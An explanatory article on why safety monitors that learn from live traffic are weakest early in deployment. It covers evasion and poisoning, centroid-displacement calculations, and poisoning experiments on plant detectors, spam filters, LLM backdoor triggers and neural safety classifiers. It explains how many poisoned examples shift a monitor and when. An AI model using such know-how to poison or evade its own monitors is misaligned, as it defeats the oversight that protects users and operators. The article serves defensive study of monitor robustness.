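# Cold start vulnerability of safety monitors that learn during early deployment

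## What a learning safety monitor is and why its first weeks differ

A safety monitor is a program that scores the inputs, outputs or users of an AI system and blocks, reroutes or flags whatever looks harmful. It is separate from the main model, which developers also train to refuse harmful requests. Users keep finding wordings that defeat this training, known as jailbreaks, and the monitor is meant to catch some of what gets through. A learning monitor is one whose model, thresholds or baseline for normal behaviour change after launch in response to data from its own use. It begins with a cold start, the period when it has too little of this data to judge reliably. Security researchers have long worried that attackers could exploit this period in detectors, and the concern now extends to some monitors for AI systems.

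### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) shows the basic mechanism of a safety monitor. The Google team trained probes to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system steps in instead of answering as usual. The model produces this activity anyway, so running the probe takes very little extra compute. The team got its lowest error rate, with wide error bars, by using the probe's score for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to a full language model.

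OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes a similar two-step arrangement. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges them and blocks high-risk responses. Monitors can also watch the AI instead of its users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company checks all tool-using traffic in its external deployment of GPT‑6 Astra for misaligned behaviour by the model.

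Suppose a company opens a new chatbot and puts a misuse monitor in front of it. Before launch, staff collect 100 example messages from the chatbot's own setting and check that each is correctly labeled harmless or harmful. The monitor scores every incoming message and blocks anything above 0.8. As traffic arrives, the monitor adds new examples to its store until it holds 10,000, and after that each new example replaces the oldest. The set of past examples that still influence a monitor is its learning window, so this window grows from 100 examples to 10,000.

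The monitor can make two kinds of errors. A false positive is a harmless event that it flags, such as a customer's question about how to report a phishing email. A false negative is a harmful event that it misses, such as a request to write a phishing email. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones.

On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, a false negative rate of about one in five for cybersecurity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the final version of a system built to protect Anthropic's Claude models would have refused 0.05% of queries over a month of real traffic. Even if every refusal were a false positive, that would be one harmless query in 2,000.

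Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, write the alarm rule out formally. Their monitor receives a safety signal *s* at each step of a model's answer, with low values meaning danger, and raises an alarm at the first step where *s* < λ. Raising λ can only add alarms, so false alarms go up and missed detections go down. But no choice of λ rescues a poor signal. When the signal came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in one set of red-teaming data. With a classifier trained for the exact task, on a different data set, they caught nearly all. (The word "online" in this work means that the monitor reads the answer as it appears. The monitor does not learn from what it reads, and a buyer who sees "online monitoring" in a product description should ask which sense the vendor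 intends.)

### Evasion, poisoning and drift

An attacker has two broad options against the chatbot's monitor. Evasion means getting a harmful input past the monitor without changing the monitor, for instance by putting a familiar request into an unfamiliar style. Poisoning means supplying data that the monitor will learn from, in order to change its later decisions. Unlike evasion, which works against any monitor, poisoning requires a way to get the attacker's data into the learning process. If it succeeds, its effects can last long after the attacker has stopped sending anything.

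Some monitors compare new events with a baseline, a stored record of normal behaviour, which poisoning can target. The chatbot's monitor might record that visitors usually send about five short messages about cards and payments, and treat a large departure from that as suspicious. An attacker who can shift the baseline can make such a departure look normal.

A monitor can also get worse without an attacker. Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in what counts as harmful, that makes an earlier model less accurate. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies a classifier that identifies household and office devices by their network traffic. The classifier loses accuracy as device behaviour changes during deployment. When the researchers labelled all new traffic every seven days and retrained the classifier on it,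 the loss almost disappeared. However, they note that real operators have the resources to label only a small fraction of traffic.

AI monitors drift too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail (another word for this kind of safety monitor) that the Shenzhen security company Sangfor sells to banks and other firms. The guardrail caught 42.6% of harmful requests for help with gambling, a category outside its original training. After retraining, it caught 98.9%.

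A safety monitor that never changes can't be poisoned by the traffic it monitors, but it becomes outdated, which is a good reason to let monitors learn.

### Four ways of learning

Monitors differ a great deal in how directly live data reaches them.

| Way of learning | What live data can change | Who or what lets the change through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen at launch | Nothing | No one needs to |
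| Retrained by staff | The next version, typically weeks later | Staff, who also pick the training data |
| Retrained by a semi-automatic pipeline | The next version, within hours or days | Automatic tests, often with a person confirming the start |
| Updated after every event | The running monitor, at once | At most a rule inside the monitor |

Ming and colleagues call deployed guardrails "predominantly static", meaning that developers train them once and freeze them at release. They are presenting an alternative, so their description deserves some skepticism, but firms have a believable reason to avoid automatic retraining. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), on classifiers that sort business documents, observes that few enterprises permit it, because a retrained model can get worse on an important class while its average accuracy improves. No one notices until a critical document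 goes to the wrong place. For a safety monitor, the equivalent would be an update that improves average accuracy but lets through a rare and dangerous kind of request.

The big AI developers mostly describe having staff retrain their monitors. The best documented case is Anthropic's Fable 5, a model launched in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that at launch almost all biology queries were blocked and sent to a less capable model. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules on allowed and disallowed content, took comments from experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful material. In Anthropic's testing, the new version cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. Staff can also move faster when they have one specific attack to stop. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New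 Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by 1 July Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked a particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

According to OpenAI's system card, the company trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activity patterns differ from one model to the next. These classifiers work on the same principle as Google's probes. Each new model therefore comes with a new classifier that has no track record in live use. A developer that releases several models a year also launches several new monitors a year, even if none of those monitors learns by itself.

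Semi-automatic pipelines are also in commercial use. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its guardrail mainly through one in which people confirm each new threat before retraining starts. *LiSA* (2026) proposes a system that falls between the rows of the table. Its base guardrail stays fixed, but the system periodically updates a separate memory of policies from users' reports of mistakes. Freezing the model does not prevent poisoning if attackers can use false reports to change a memory that helps decide the verdict.

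Updating after every event is the least common approach for monitors of AI systems, and none of the accounts from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or Sangfor describes a monitor that does it. The closest example is a research system described in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guardrail that detects inputs unlike its training data and continues training on them. In one experiment, the researchers updated a single copy on ten kinds of attack in turn, without resetting it. In one version of the experiment, they stopped training on each attack once the guardrail blocked 95% of it. Ming and colleagues later tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats of their own. On two kinds of misinformation, the detector never flagged the inputs as unusual, so the guardrail never adapted.

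For these reasons, worries about poisoning a young monitor apply only partly to AI systems in 2026. An attacker who floods the chatbot with messages in its first week does not change a frozen or staff-retrained classifier that week. The messages could still influence later training if staff draw examples from live traffic, but this route is slow and the messages have to get past staff. The worry applies fully to monitors like the one in the chatbot example, which learns from examples no one has checked, and to the parts of other systems that adapt locally, such as memories, thresholds and records of individual users.

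### Silent, badly calibrated, easily moved

"The monitor is weak at first" can mean three different things, and they call for different remedies.

The monitor may be silent because its operator holds back alerts while it learns. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019) describes pH, a detector that learns which sequences of requests a program normally makes to the operating system. pH trains before it starts to detect, and by default it waits a week before it marks a program's profile as normal. An intruder who misuses the program during training sets off no alarm. Many commercial security products have a similar learning period. In the chatbot example, an operator might log scores for two weeks without blocking anyone. A phisher would then succeed on day three even if the monitor gave the request an accurate score of 0.95.

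A badly calibrated monitor acts, but it has had too little data to set its thresholds well. Suppose the chatbot's threshold wrongly blocks one harmless message in fifty. Staff who test it on 100 harmless examples would see no errors about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100), and in those cases they would launch it believing it was nearly perfect.

Reiss, Kour and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence on calibration and related problems in *From Zero to Hero*, a study of newly deployed chatbots that must recognise questions outside their remit. They fed detectors a stream of unlabelled queries, 5% of them out of scope, and measured how well each detector ranked out-of-scope queries above in-scope ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On a set of banking questions, a detector that relied only on the queries it had seen averaged 64.8 over the first tenth of the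 stream (roughly 50 queries) and 82.2 over the whole stream. One that relied only on written descriptions of the permitted topics scored 83.1 throughout. A detector that combined the two averaged 82.3 over the first tenth and 89.2 overall.

So learning from scratch hurt performance at the start, and a decent prior description prevented most of that loss. This pattern did not hold on a larger set with 50 permitted topics, where the observation-only detector scored 76.7 early and 75.3 over the full stream, so more data did not help it. The out-of-scope queries came from standard data sets, and no one was trying to fool the detector, so the experiment measures early inaccuracy but does not show whether an attacker could exploit the detector early on.

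Monitors that never learn can also be poorly calibrated. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, a mismatch that does not improve with time. Poor calibration does not always help attackers. Anthropic chose to err towards false positives at the Fable 5 launch, so users had harmless questions blocked. It told Axios in June that it was being more conservative at first and would improve on that over time (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

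The remaining weakness, which only learning monitors have, is that a young monitor may shift easily because each new example carries a lot of weight. If the chatbot's monitor represents normal messages by a plain average of its examples, the 101st message has a weight of 1/101, while a message that arrives once the window is full has a weight of 1/10,000. Ten messages planted by an attacker would make up 9% of the examples after the first 100 messages, but only 0.1% of a full window. A monitor that uses local examples only to make small adjustments to a large general classifier would shift less, and a frozen monitor would not shift at all.

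These weaknesses can occur separately. Switching alerts on earlier ends the silence but doesn't fix the other two. Freezing the monitor after its first 100 examples stops anyone from shifting its judgments, but also locks in any calibration error. The Constitutional Classifiers++ trial was a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. The silence in such a deployment is deliberate, and it need not leave a gap in protection if an older safeguard stays in force.

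The weaknesses also last for different lengths of time. The monitor's silent period ends on a date the operator sets. How easily the monitor can be moved depends on how much data has arrived, so "the first weeks" is loose shorthand for a quantity of data. If every message enters the store, a chatbot with 2,000 messages a day fills its window in five days, while one with 200 a day takes seven weeks.

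### Why intrusion detection met the problem first

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network for break-ins. Some of these systems look for traces of known attacks. Others, called anomaly detectors, build a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it, so in principle they can catch attacks no one has seen before. SRI, the research institute that developed an early detector called NIDES, described a component that "adaptively learns what is normal" for individual users, groups, remote hosts and the system as a whole.

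Normal activity differs from one network to the next, so a vendor cannot ship the baseline with the product. The detector has to learn it on site from live traffic, and the operator usually cannot prove that no intruder is already inside. *Cyber Anomaly Detection Using Graph-node Role-dynamics* (2018) states that if the training data includes an attack, the attack becomes part of the definition of normal, and the detector then misses it.

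The same work gives some reasons to be less concerned. Malicious activity is rare, so a given training period will probably contain little of it. If an attack stops after training, the detector can pick up the change. Later stages of a break-in also tend to leave traces that earlier stages did not, and those would still look anomalous. These are fair points about an intruder who happens to be present during training, but they are weaker against one who knows when the detector is learning and can choose what to do in that time.

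Researchers still consider contaminated training data a problem. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines detectors for factories and utilities that train only on records assumed to be normal. An adversary slips attack data into those records, up to a tenth of the size of the clean set. The study keeps its calibration and test data clean, which it acknowledges may be optimistic.

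Most AI safety classifiers avoid the worst of this because they learn to recognize harm from labelled examples that staff assembled before launch, and a request for help with a cyberattack looks much the same whichever chatbot receives it. They are most like an anomaly detector on an unfamiliar network when they keep a baseline for each user. Every new account then starts with no history, and the monitor learns what is normal for that account entirely from data its owner supplies.

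## Calculating how far an attacker could move a new monitor

When a monitor with a baseline learns from a new example, the baseline shifts slightly. Researchers have calculated how much an attacker can gain from this against a centroid detector, which stores the average of past events and flags any new event that lies too far from it. The method is crude, but several intrusion detection systems have used it, and it is simple enough to allow mathematical proofs.

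*Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits the first analysis to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Nelson and Joseph assumed a detector that never discards data, and reached reassuring conclusions. The fullest later treatment is Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), a short version of which appeared as *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). They considered detectors that discard old data and attackers who have to share the traffic with honest users. They found that discarding old data helps the attacker a great deal, but that honest traffic puts a hard limit on what the attacker can achieve.

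### How the detector learns

The operator of a centroid detector first turns each event into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. In the chatbot example, the numbers might record the length of a message and how often certain words appear in it. The detector averages its *n* past points to get a centre *c*, and the operator chooses a radius *r*. The detector flags a new point *x* if its distance from the centre, ‖*x* − *c*‖, is greater than *r*. Otherwise it accepts the point and includes it in the average, so only accepted points move the centre.

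The radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov justify this by noting that operators usually set it by hand after looking at some alarms, and that attackers could also poison a radius that adjusted itself.

Now suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful event *A* that currently lies outside the radius. The attacker can add data but cannot change or delete what the detector already holds. If the added data drags the centre far enough towards *A*, the detector will accept it. The measure of progress is the relative displacement:

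D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

Here c₀ is the centre before the attack, cᵢ is the centre after *i* new points, and *a* is a vector of length one pointing from c₀ towards *A*. D measures only the centre's movement in the direction of *a*, in radii. If *A* lies 0.2 radii outside the boundary, the attacker needs D = 0.2.

### If the detector never forgets

Suppose that the detector starts with *n* honest points, keeps everything, and then receives data only from the attacker. The *k*-th attack point brings the total to *n* + *k*, so it moves the average by 1/(*n* + *k*) of the distance between the point and the old centre. That distance is at most *r*, because the detector would discard anything further away. Each attack point therefore adds at most 1/(*n* + *k*) to D, and after *i* of them:

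D ≤ 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The last step holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between *n* and *n* + *i*. Turning the formula around gives the least number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

An attacker needs at least about 172 points to move a chatbot monitor's centre by one radius if the monitor stores 100 examples, and at least about 17,183 if it stores 10,000. The number of points needed is proportional to the amount of honest data the monitor had when the attack began, which is the clearest mathematical reason to expect a new monitor to be easier to move.

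The number of points an attacker needs also grows exponentially with distance, because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average and reduce the effect of later ones. Moving the centre three radii takes about eleven times as many points as moving it one. Nelson and Joseph were optimistic because of this exponential growth.

### If the detector forgets

With unlimited memory, however, honest changes move the centre just as slowly as an attack does. Suppose the chatbot's bank launches a new product and customers start writing different kinds of messages. A monitor whose centre is the average of 10,000 old messages needs another 10,000 to move it halfway to the new average. At 200 messages a day, that takes 50 days. Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector with unlimited memory largely loses the ability to adapt.

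Most learning detectors therefore keep a fixed window of *n* points and remove something whenever they add something. The easiest rule to analyse removes one point's worth of the current average. Each accepted attack point then moves the centre by up to 1/*n* of a radius, however many came before it, and the best possible attack achieves:

D = i/n

The number of points the attacker needs now grows in proportion to the distance the centre has to move. With a full window of 10,000 points, moving the centre one radius takes 10,000 points. Kloft and Laskov conclude that such a detector "cannot be considered secure" if the attacker controls all the incoming data.

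| Displacement needed | 100 examples, no forgetting | Fixed window of 100 | 10,000 examples, no forgetting | Fixed window of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 radii | 7 | 6 | 619 | 600 |
| 0.18 radii | 20 | 18 | 1,973 | 1,800 |
| 1 radius | 172 | 100 | 17,183 | 10,000 |
| 3 radii | 1,909 | 300 | 190,856 | 30,000 |

The two small distances are the realistic ones, at least for web attacks. Kloft and Laskov measured twenty real exploits, and all of them lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. At these distances, the number of remembered examples changes the result a hundredfold, but forgetting barely affects it because the exponential curve is still almost straight.

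Removing a random point gives the same result on average. The chatbot's monitor removes its oldest example, which Kloft and Laskov treat as roughly equivalent, but this rule helps the attacker somewhat more because the oldest examples are honest ones from before the attack, so the window loses honest data faster. Each attack point then moves the centre by about (1 + D)/*n* radii instead of 1/*n*, and the centre has moved one radius after about 6,930 points instead of 10,000.

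Another rule replaces the stored point most similar to the new one, to keep the window varied. Kloft and Laskov tested this in a simulation with 100 starting points and 500 attack points. The centre still moved in a straight line, and it moved faster when each point consisted of more numbers. With 100 numbers per point, the rule was even less secure than removing the average. Describing a real message usually takes many numbers, so this rule is unlikely to protect a monitor.

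Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, which slows an attack but doesn't stop it. A monitor with a window of 100 is as easy to move in its second year as on its first day.

### If honest users are sending messages too

The calculation so far has been for an attacker who supplies all the new data. In a busy service, honest messages also arrive and pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov model this by assuming that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, the attacker's share, and from an honest user otherwise. They also assume that honest points average out at the original centre.

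On average, then, each new point has two effects. The attacker's contribution pushes D up by ν/*n*. The honest contribution pulls it down by (1 − ν)D/*n*, a pull that gets stronger as the centre moves further away. The two cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement approaches a limit:

D → ν / (1 − ν)

If the event the attacker wants accepted lies further outside the boundary than this, the attack fails on average, however long it continues. An attacker with 1% of the data can move the centre by about 0.01 radii, with 10% by 0.11 radii, and with 50% by one radius.

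Suppose an attacker sends the chatbot 200 messages a day. Shortly after launch, with only 200 honest messages a day, the attacker supplies half the data and the limit is one radius. When honest traffic reaches 19,800 messages a day, the same attacker supplies 1% of the data and the limit is about 0.01 of a radius. The limit falls about a hundredfold because honest traffic has grown, even if the operator hasn't improved the monitor.

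The limit does not depend on *n*. A larger memory slows the attack down, but only a smaller share reduces how far the attack can eventually get. The full formula for the expected displacement after *i* points includes both:

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1−ν)

The part in square brackets starts at zero and climbs towards one, more slowly when *n* is large. This formula assumes that the window is already full. A new monitor's window is still growing, but the same balance of pushes and pulls gives a similar formula, in which the part in square brackets becomes approximately 1 − (*n*/(*n* + *i*))^(1−ν) and *n* is the number of examples at launch. The table compares a new chatbot monitor with a mature one when the attacker sends 200 of the 400 messages each day.

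| Time since the attack began | New monitor, starting with 100 examples | Mature monitor, full window of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.55 radii | 0.02 radii |
| 1 week | 0.81 radii | 0.13 radii |
| 25 days | 0.90 radii | 0.39 radii |

In this model, by the end of the first day of an attack, a new monitor's centre has moved about three times as far as any of the twenty web exploits would have required, while a mature monitor's centre has not moved far enough for any of them. The eventual limit is the same for both monitors.

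If the monitor instead launches into heavy traffic, with 19,800 honest messages on the first day, it fills its window in about twelve hours and the attacker's expected gain stays near 0.01 throughout. So a monitor's age matters mainly because new services tend to have few honest users. A company that adds a monitor to a popular product can get through the dangerous period within hours if the monitor learns from all the traffic.

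These figures are averages, and chance matters more when the window is small. For an attacker's share of 1%, the formulas in Kloft and Laskov allow a standard deviation of up to about 0.07 radii in a window of 100 and 0.007 in a window of 10,000. In the smaller window, chance could move the centre much further than the attacker does.

Forgetting also has one advantage once the attacker stops. A full window of 10,000 loses half of its displacement after roughly 7,000 more honest messages, which takes about five weeks at 200 messages a day or less than nine hours at 19,800. An unlimited memory never drops the poisoned examples, so halving the displacement takes as many new honest messages as the memory already holds.

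### Stopping the learning when false positives rise

The argument above omits an effect that speeds up the attack. As the centre moves towards the attacker's target, some honest messages on the opposite side end up outside the radius. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back.

Those discarded messages are also a warning sign, because each one is a false positive. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a rule: if the false positive rate rises above a chosen level α, stop learning and go back to an earlier safe state. They prove that with this rule the expected displacement can never exceed:

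(ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α))

If α is 0.5%, this comes to 1.01 radii for an attacker with half the data, compared with 1 before. For an attacker with 1% of the data, it comes to 0.015, compared with 0.010. So the proof shows that roughly the same limit still holds when the detector can reject honest data, but not that the rule improves on it. In practice the rule might stop a big shift much sooner, because a centre that has moved half a radius will usually cause many false alarms. But if honest messages are all close together near the centre, the detector could move a long way before it rejected any of them.

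In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov chose an α of 0.5% to catch attacks without constantly interrupting normal learning. They measured the false positive rate on 500 requests that they had set aside and knew to be harmless. For live use, they suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate confidently, and only then letting the detector learn from it.

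This rule works well on a busy network, but less well for a new chatbot. With 200 honest messages a day, a false positive rate of 0.5% means one false alarm a day. Staff would need around ten days to tell that rate from one twice as high (10 alarms against 20), and they would have to check by hand that the alarms were false. On the figures above, an attacker who sends half the traffic could have moved a new monitor by more than 0.8 radii by then. The rule is therefore least useful early in deployment, when the monitor is easiest to move, unless the operator delays learning until staff have checked enough alarms or keeps a vetted set of harmless messages to test against.

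### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov checked their results on 2,950 web requests, drawn at random from 145,069 recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute. They also generated 69 attack examples from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit that security staff use to test their own systems. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Using these sequences, the centroid detector was accurate before any poisoning, scoring 0.987 out of 1 on a measure that covers only false positive rates below 1%.

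In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all the incoming data. The detector started with 250 requests and used the rule that replaces the most similar one. The attack succeeded for all 20 exploits after replacing 2% to 35% of the starting requests, or roughly 5 to 88 of them. Progress was linear, as in the simulation, but about half as fast as the formula D = i/n predicts. One reason is that the attacker had to build real requests, which could only approximate the mathematically ideal points.

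They then calculated the share of traffic, ν, that an attacker would need for each exploit. Rearranging the limit gives ν = D/(1 + D), where D is the exploit's distance from the boundary. With 1,000 training requests, the required share ranged from 5.5% for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the furthest.

To test these predictions, they simulated attacks for the two extremes, this time using the removal rule from the proofs. For the furthest exploit, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the nearest, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. The formula was accurate to within a percentage point or two in both cases, despite the theory's many simplifications.

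If the same thresholds applied to the chatbot, the attacker with 200 messages a day could no longer hide the furthest exploit once honest traffic passed about 1,100 messages a day, or the nearest once it reached about 3,400. These numbers only demonstrate the method, because there is no good reason to expect chat messages to give the same distances as web requests. An operator could apply the method by measuring how far known harmful messages lie from the monitor's own boundary, then calculating what share of traffic an attacker would need to bring them inside it.

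The detector started each of these tests with clean data, which a newly launched monitor may not have, and all the normal requests came from one institute.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI monitors

The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its current state exactly. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption with the standard security principle that a system should not depend on its design staying secret. They add that someone who can observe the same network traffic can reconstruct the model fairly well. An outsider attacking a chatbot would usually know much less, since companies do not normally publish their monitors' scores. Such an attacker would need more attack points than calculated, so the analysis overstates the risk rather than understating it.

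The proofs also work for kernel methods, which let a single centre represent normal regions with complicated shapes, so having only one centre is less restrictive than it sounds. With these methods too, the theory may overestimate the attacker, because an ideal attack point might not correspond to any message a person could write.

The assumption that the detector learns only from accepted data matters much more, because it prevents any single point from moving the centre by more than *r*/*n*. If the chatbot's monitor also learned from messages it had flagged, a few extreme ones could move the centre much further than the formulas allow. An operator who wants to rely on these bounds should therefore check that the monitor excludes flagged data from learning. Even then, the bounds measure movement from a clean starting point, so they offer no protection if the first examples contain attacks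 that no one has removed.

The centroid model fits AI systems best where a monitor keeps a separate baseline for each user. An attacker supplies all the data from their own account, so other users' honest traffic doesn't limit how far they can move its baseline. Only the size of the monitor's memory slows them down. If the monitor keeps the last 100 messages from an account and the attacker sends five a day, they could move the centre by a full radius in about three weeks.

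Most AI safety monitors are neural classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and guarantees for centroids fit them much less well. A neural network does not store an average, so there is no simple ceiling on how much one example can change it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee a little beyond centroids. It calculates a ceiling on the harm from an attacker who watches the learner and adapts to each update. In tests on image data with 1% to 5% of examples poisoned, none of the attacks the researchers tried exceeded the ceiling. But they could calculate it only for estimates of an average and for linear classifiers, and they leave deep learning to future work. The ceiling also applies to average harm over an indefinitely long run, which a bad first month would hardly change, so it does not show how much damage an attacker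 could do during a cold start.

In neural networks, honest data may not dilute poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a behaviour that appeared only after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, a share that would have almost no effect in the centroid model.

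Unlike a safety monitor, the models in that experiment generated text instead of classifying it, and the main experiments covered initial training on huge amounts of text. However, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to how developers build monitors. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The attack still needed some minimum number of poisoned documents, since 100 were not enough in the main experiments. Further training on clean data also weakened the planted behaviour, but slowly.

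*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Poisoning 1% of the 6,000 examples used to retrain a neural safety classifier could produce false positive rates of up to 100% on targeted kinds of harmless requests and false negative rates of up to 96% on harmful ones. In the centroid model, by contrast, an attacker with a 1% share can move the centre by only about a hundredth of a radius.

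If a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to compromise such a classifier, one with a year of honest data may be about as easy to poison as one launched last week. Its operator then can't rely on honest traffic to dilute the poisoned examples, and has to control which examples enter training at every update.

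## What experiments and launches show about early exploitation

The centroid calculations predict that a monitor is easiest to move when it is new, because it holds few examples and may have few honest users. Experiments on other kinds of detector partly support this, but in one of them a mail filter failed despite having 10,000 training messages. Research on software flaws gives a reason to expect the opposite, since attackers need time to learn how a new system works.

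### Two studies of the same water plant

Some factories and utilities use a detector that watches their sensors for signs of attack and retrains regularly on live data to keep up with drift. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found such a detector hard to poison, but *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported poisoning a nearly identical one in most tests.

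Both studies used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four more days with 36 staged attacks, with 51 sensor readings and machine states logged every second. In a typical attack, a sensor shows a low water level when the tank is full, so the plant keeps filling it until it overflows.

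The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal readings, it reconstructs those well and unfamiliar ones badly. It raises an alarm when a reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold, usually 0.2 on a scale where normal readings span 1.

In both studies, the attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including its retraining schedule. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the poisoned readings have to stay below the alarm threshold. The attacker must also avoid making the detector raise alarms on clean data, because that would alert the operator.

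Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten of the recorded attacks and could not hide any at full strength. They could hide four after weakening them to between 34% and 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no poisoning because the weakened version was already under the threshold, and tightening the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Giving the detector two more related sensors stopped the other three.

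The 2021 study tested seven attacks, each with two poisoning methods and four settings for how many consecutive readings the detector examined together. Poisoning succeeded in 45 of the 56 combinations, including at least one for each attack. The successful attempts needed between 1 and 39 batches of false readings.

Kravchik and colleagues do not discuss why their results differ from the earlier ones, so any explanation has to come from comparing the two designs. The extra sensors do not explain the difference, because for two of the attacks the detector used the same four sensors in both studies, yet poisoning failed in 2020 and succeeded in 2021.

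A better explanation is that the first study's attacker had too little information. Someone who falsifies a sensor reading would normally know the true one, but the public recordings of the attacks contain only the false one. Kravchik and Shabtai used the recordings as they were. For the later study, the researchers tried to reconstruct the true readings, decided their estimates would distort the experiment, and instead applied the same kinds of falsification to recordings of normal operation.

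This probably helped the attacker in other ways. The remaining sensors kept showing a normal plant, and no change was larger than the sensor's normal range. In 2020, by contrast, one of the recorded attacks showed a water level of 1.81 when the highest level in training was 1.0. Neither result measures how hard a real plant is to poison, because the first study handicapped its attacker and the second probably favoured it.

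The answer is also uncertain because fixed recordings cannot react to false readings as a real plant would. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore moved to a simulated chemical plant whose controls respond to sensor readings. The attacker aimed to force a shutdown without any early warning. All four attacks succeeded, after 4 to 11 batches of false readings. The detector raised no alarm in three of them, and in the fourth it raised one only just before the plant shut down.

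These attackers needed a lot of knowledge, though. The researchers had to run extensive trials on the simulator to learn how the plant would react. In separate tests on artificial signals, data prepared to poison the autoencoder failed in all 70 configurations against a different type of neural network. Running two detectors with different settings side by side also made poisoning harder. Hiding one test attack from both took 62 batches, compared with 8 and 5 when each ran alone.

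### What the plant studies suggest about age

None of the three studies compared a new detector with an old one. The 2020 study by Kravchik and Shabtai came closest, by varying the size of the training set in tests on artificial signals. The amount of poisoned data the attacker needed grew almost in proportion to the training set. The attacker needed little poisoned data only when the attack was weak and the training set was small.

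So at least one neural network behaved much as the centroid formula predicts, unlike the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, where more clean data gave little protection. The type of attack may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues planted a response to a rare trigger phrase, and ordinary text contains nothing that would contradict it. The attacker in the water plant has to change what the detector expects from a sensor, and every normal reading pulls that expectation back. If so, age protects monitors that keep a baseline much better than classifiers that learn from labelled examples.

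The plant studies apply most directly to monitors that keep a baseline for each user, since the attacker controls one sensor much as a user controls one account. But Kravchik and Shabtai think their detector was robust partly because the laws of physics constrain how a plant's sensor readings relate to each other. A user's messages have no comparable constraint, so a user's baseline is probably easier to poison than a water tank's.

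### A mail filter with 10,000 training messages

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns a score for each word from how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and combines the scores of the words in a new message. The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on all the mail it receives.

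In one experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were all correctly labeled as spam, so an employee who checked the labels would have found nothing wrong.

The attack made the filter mark legitimate mail as spam but had little effect on how it treated actual spam. This could still help a spammer, because people who keep losing legitimate mail may switch the filter off. The operator of an AI monitor would face similar pressure if poisoning made the monitor block many harmless requests.

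Another version of the attack targeted a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 5,000 messages in the inbox and 300 attack messages, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases.

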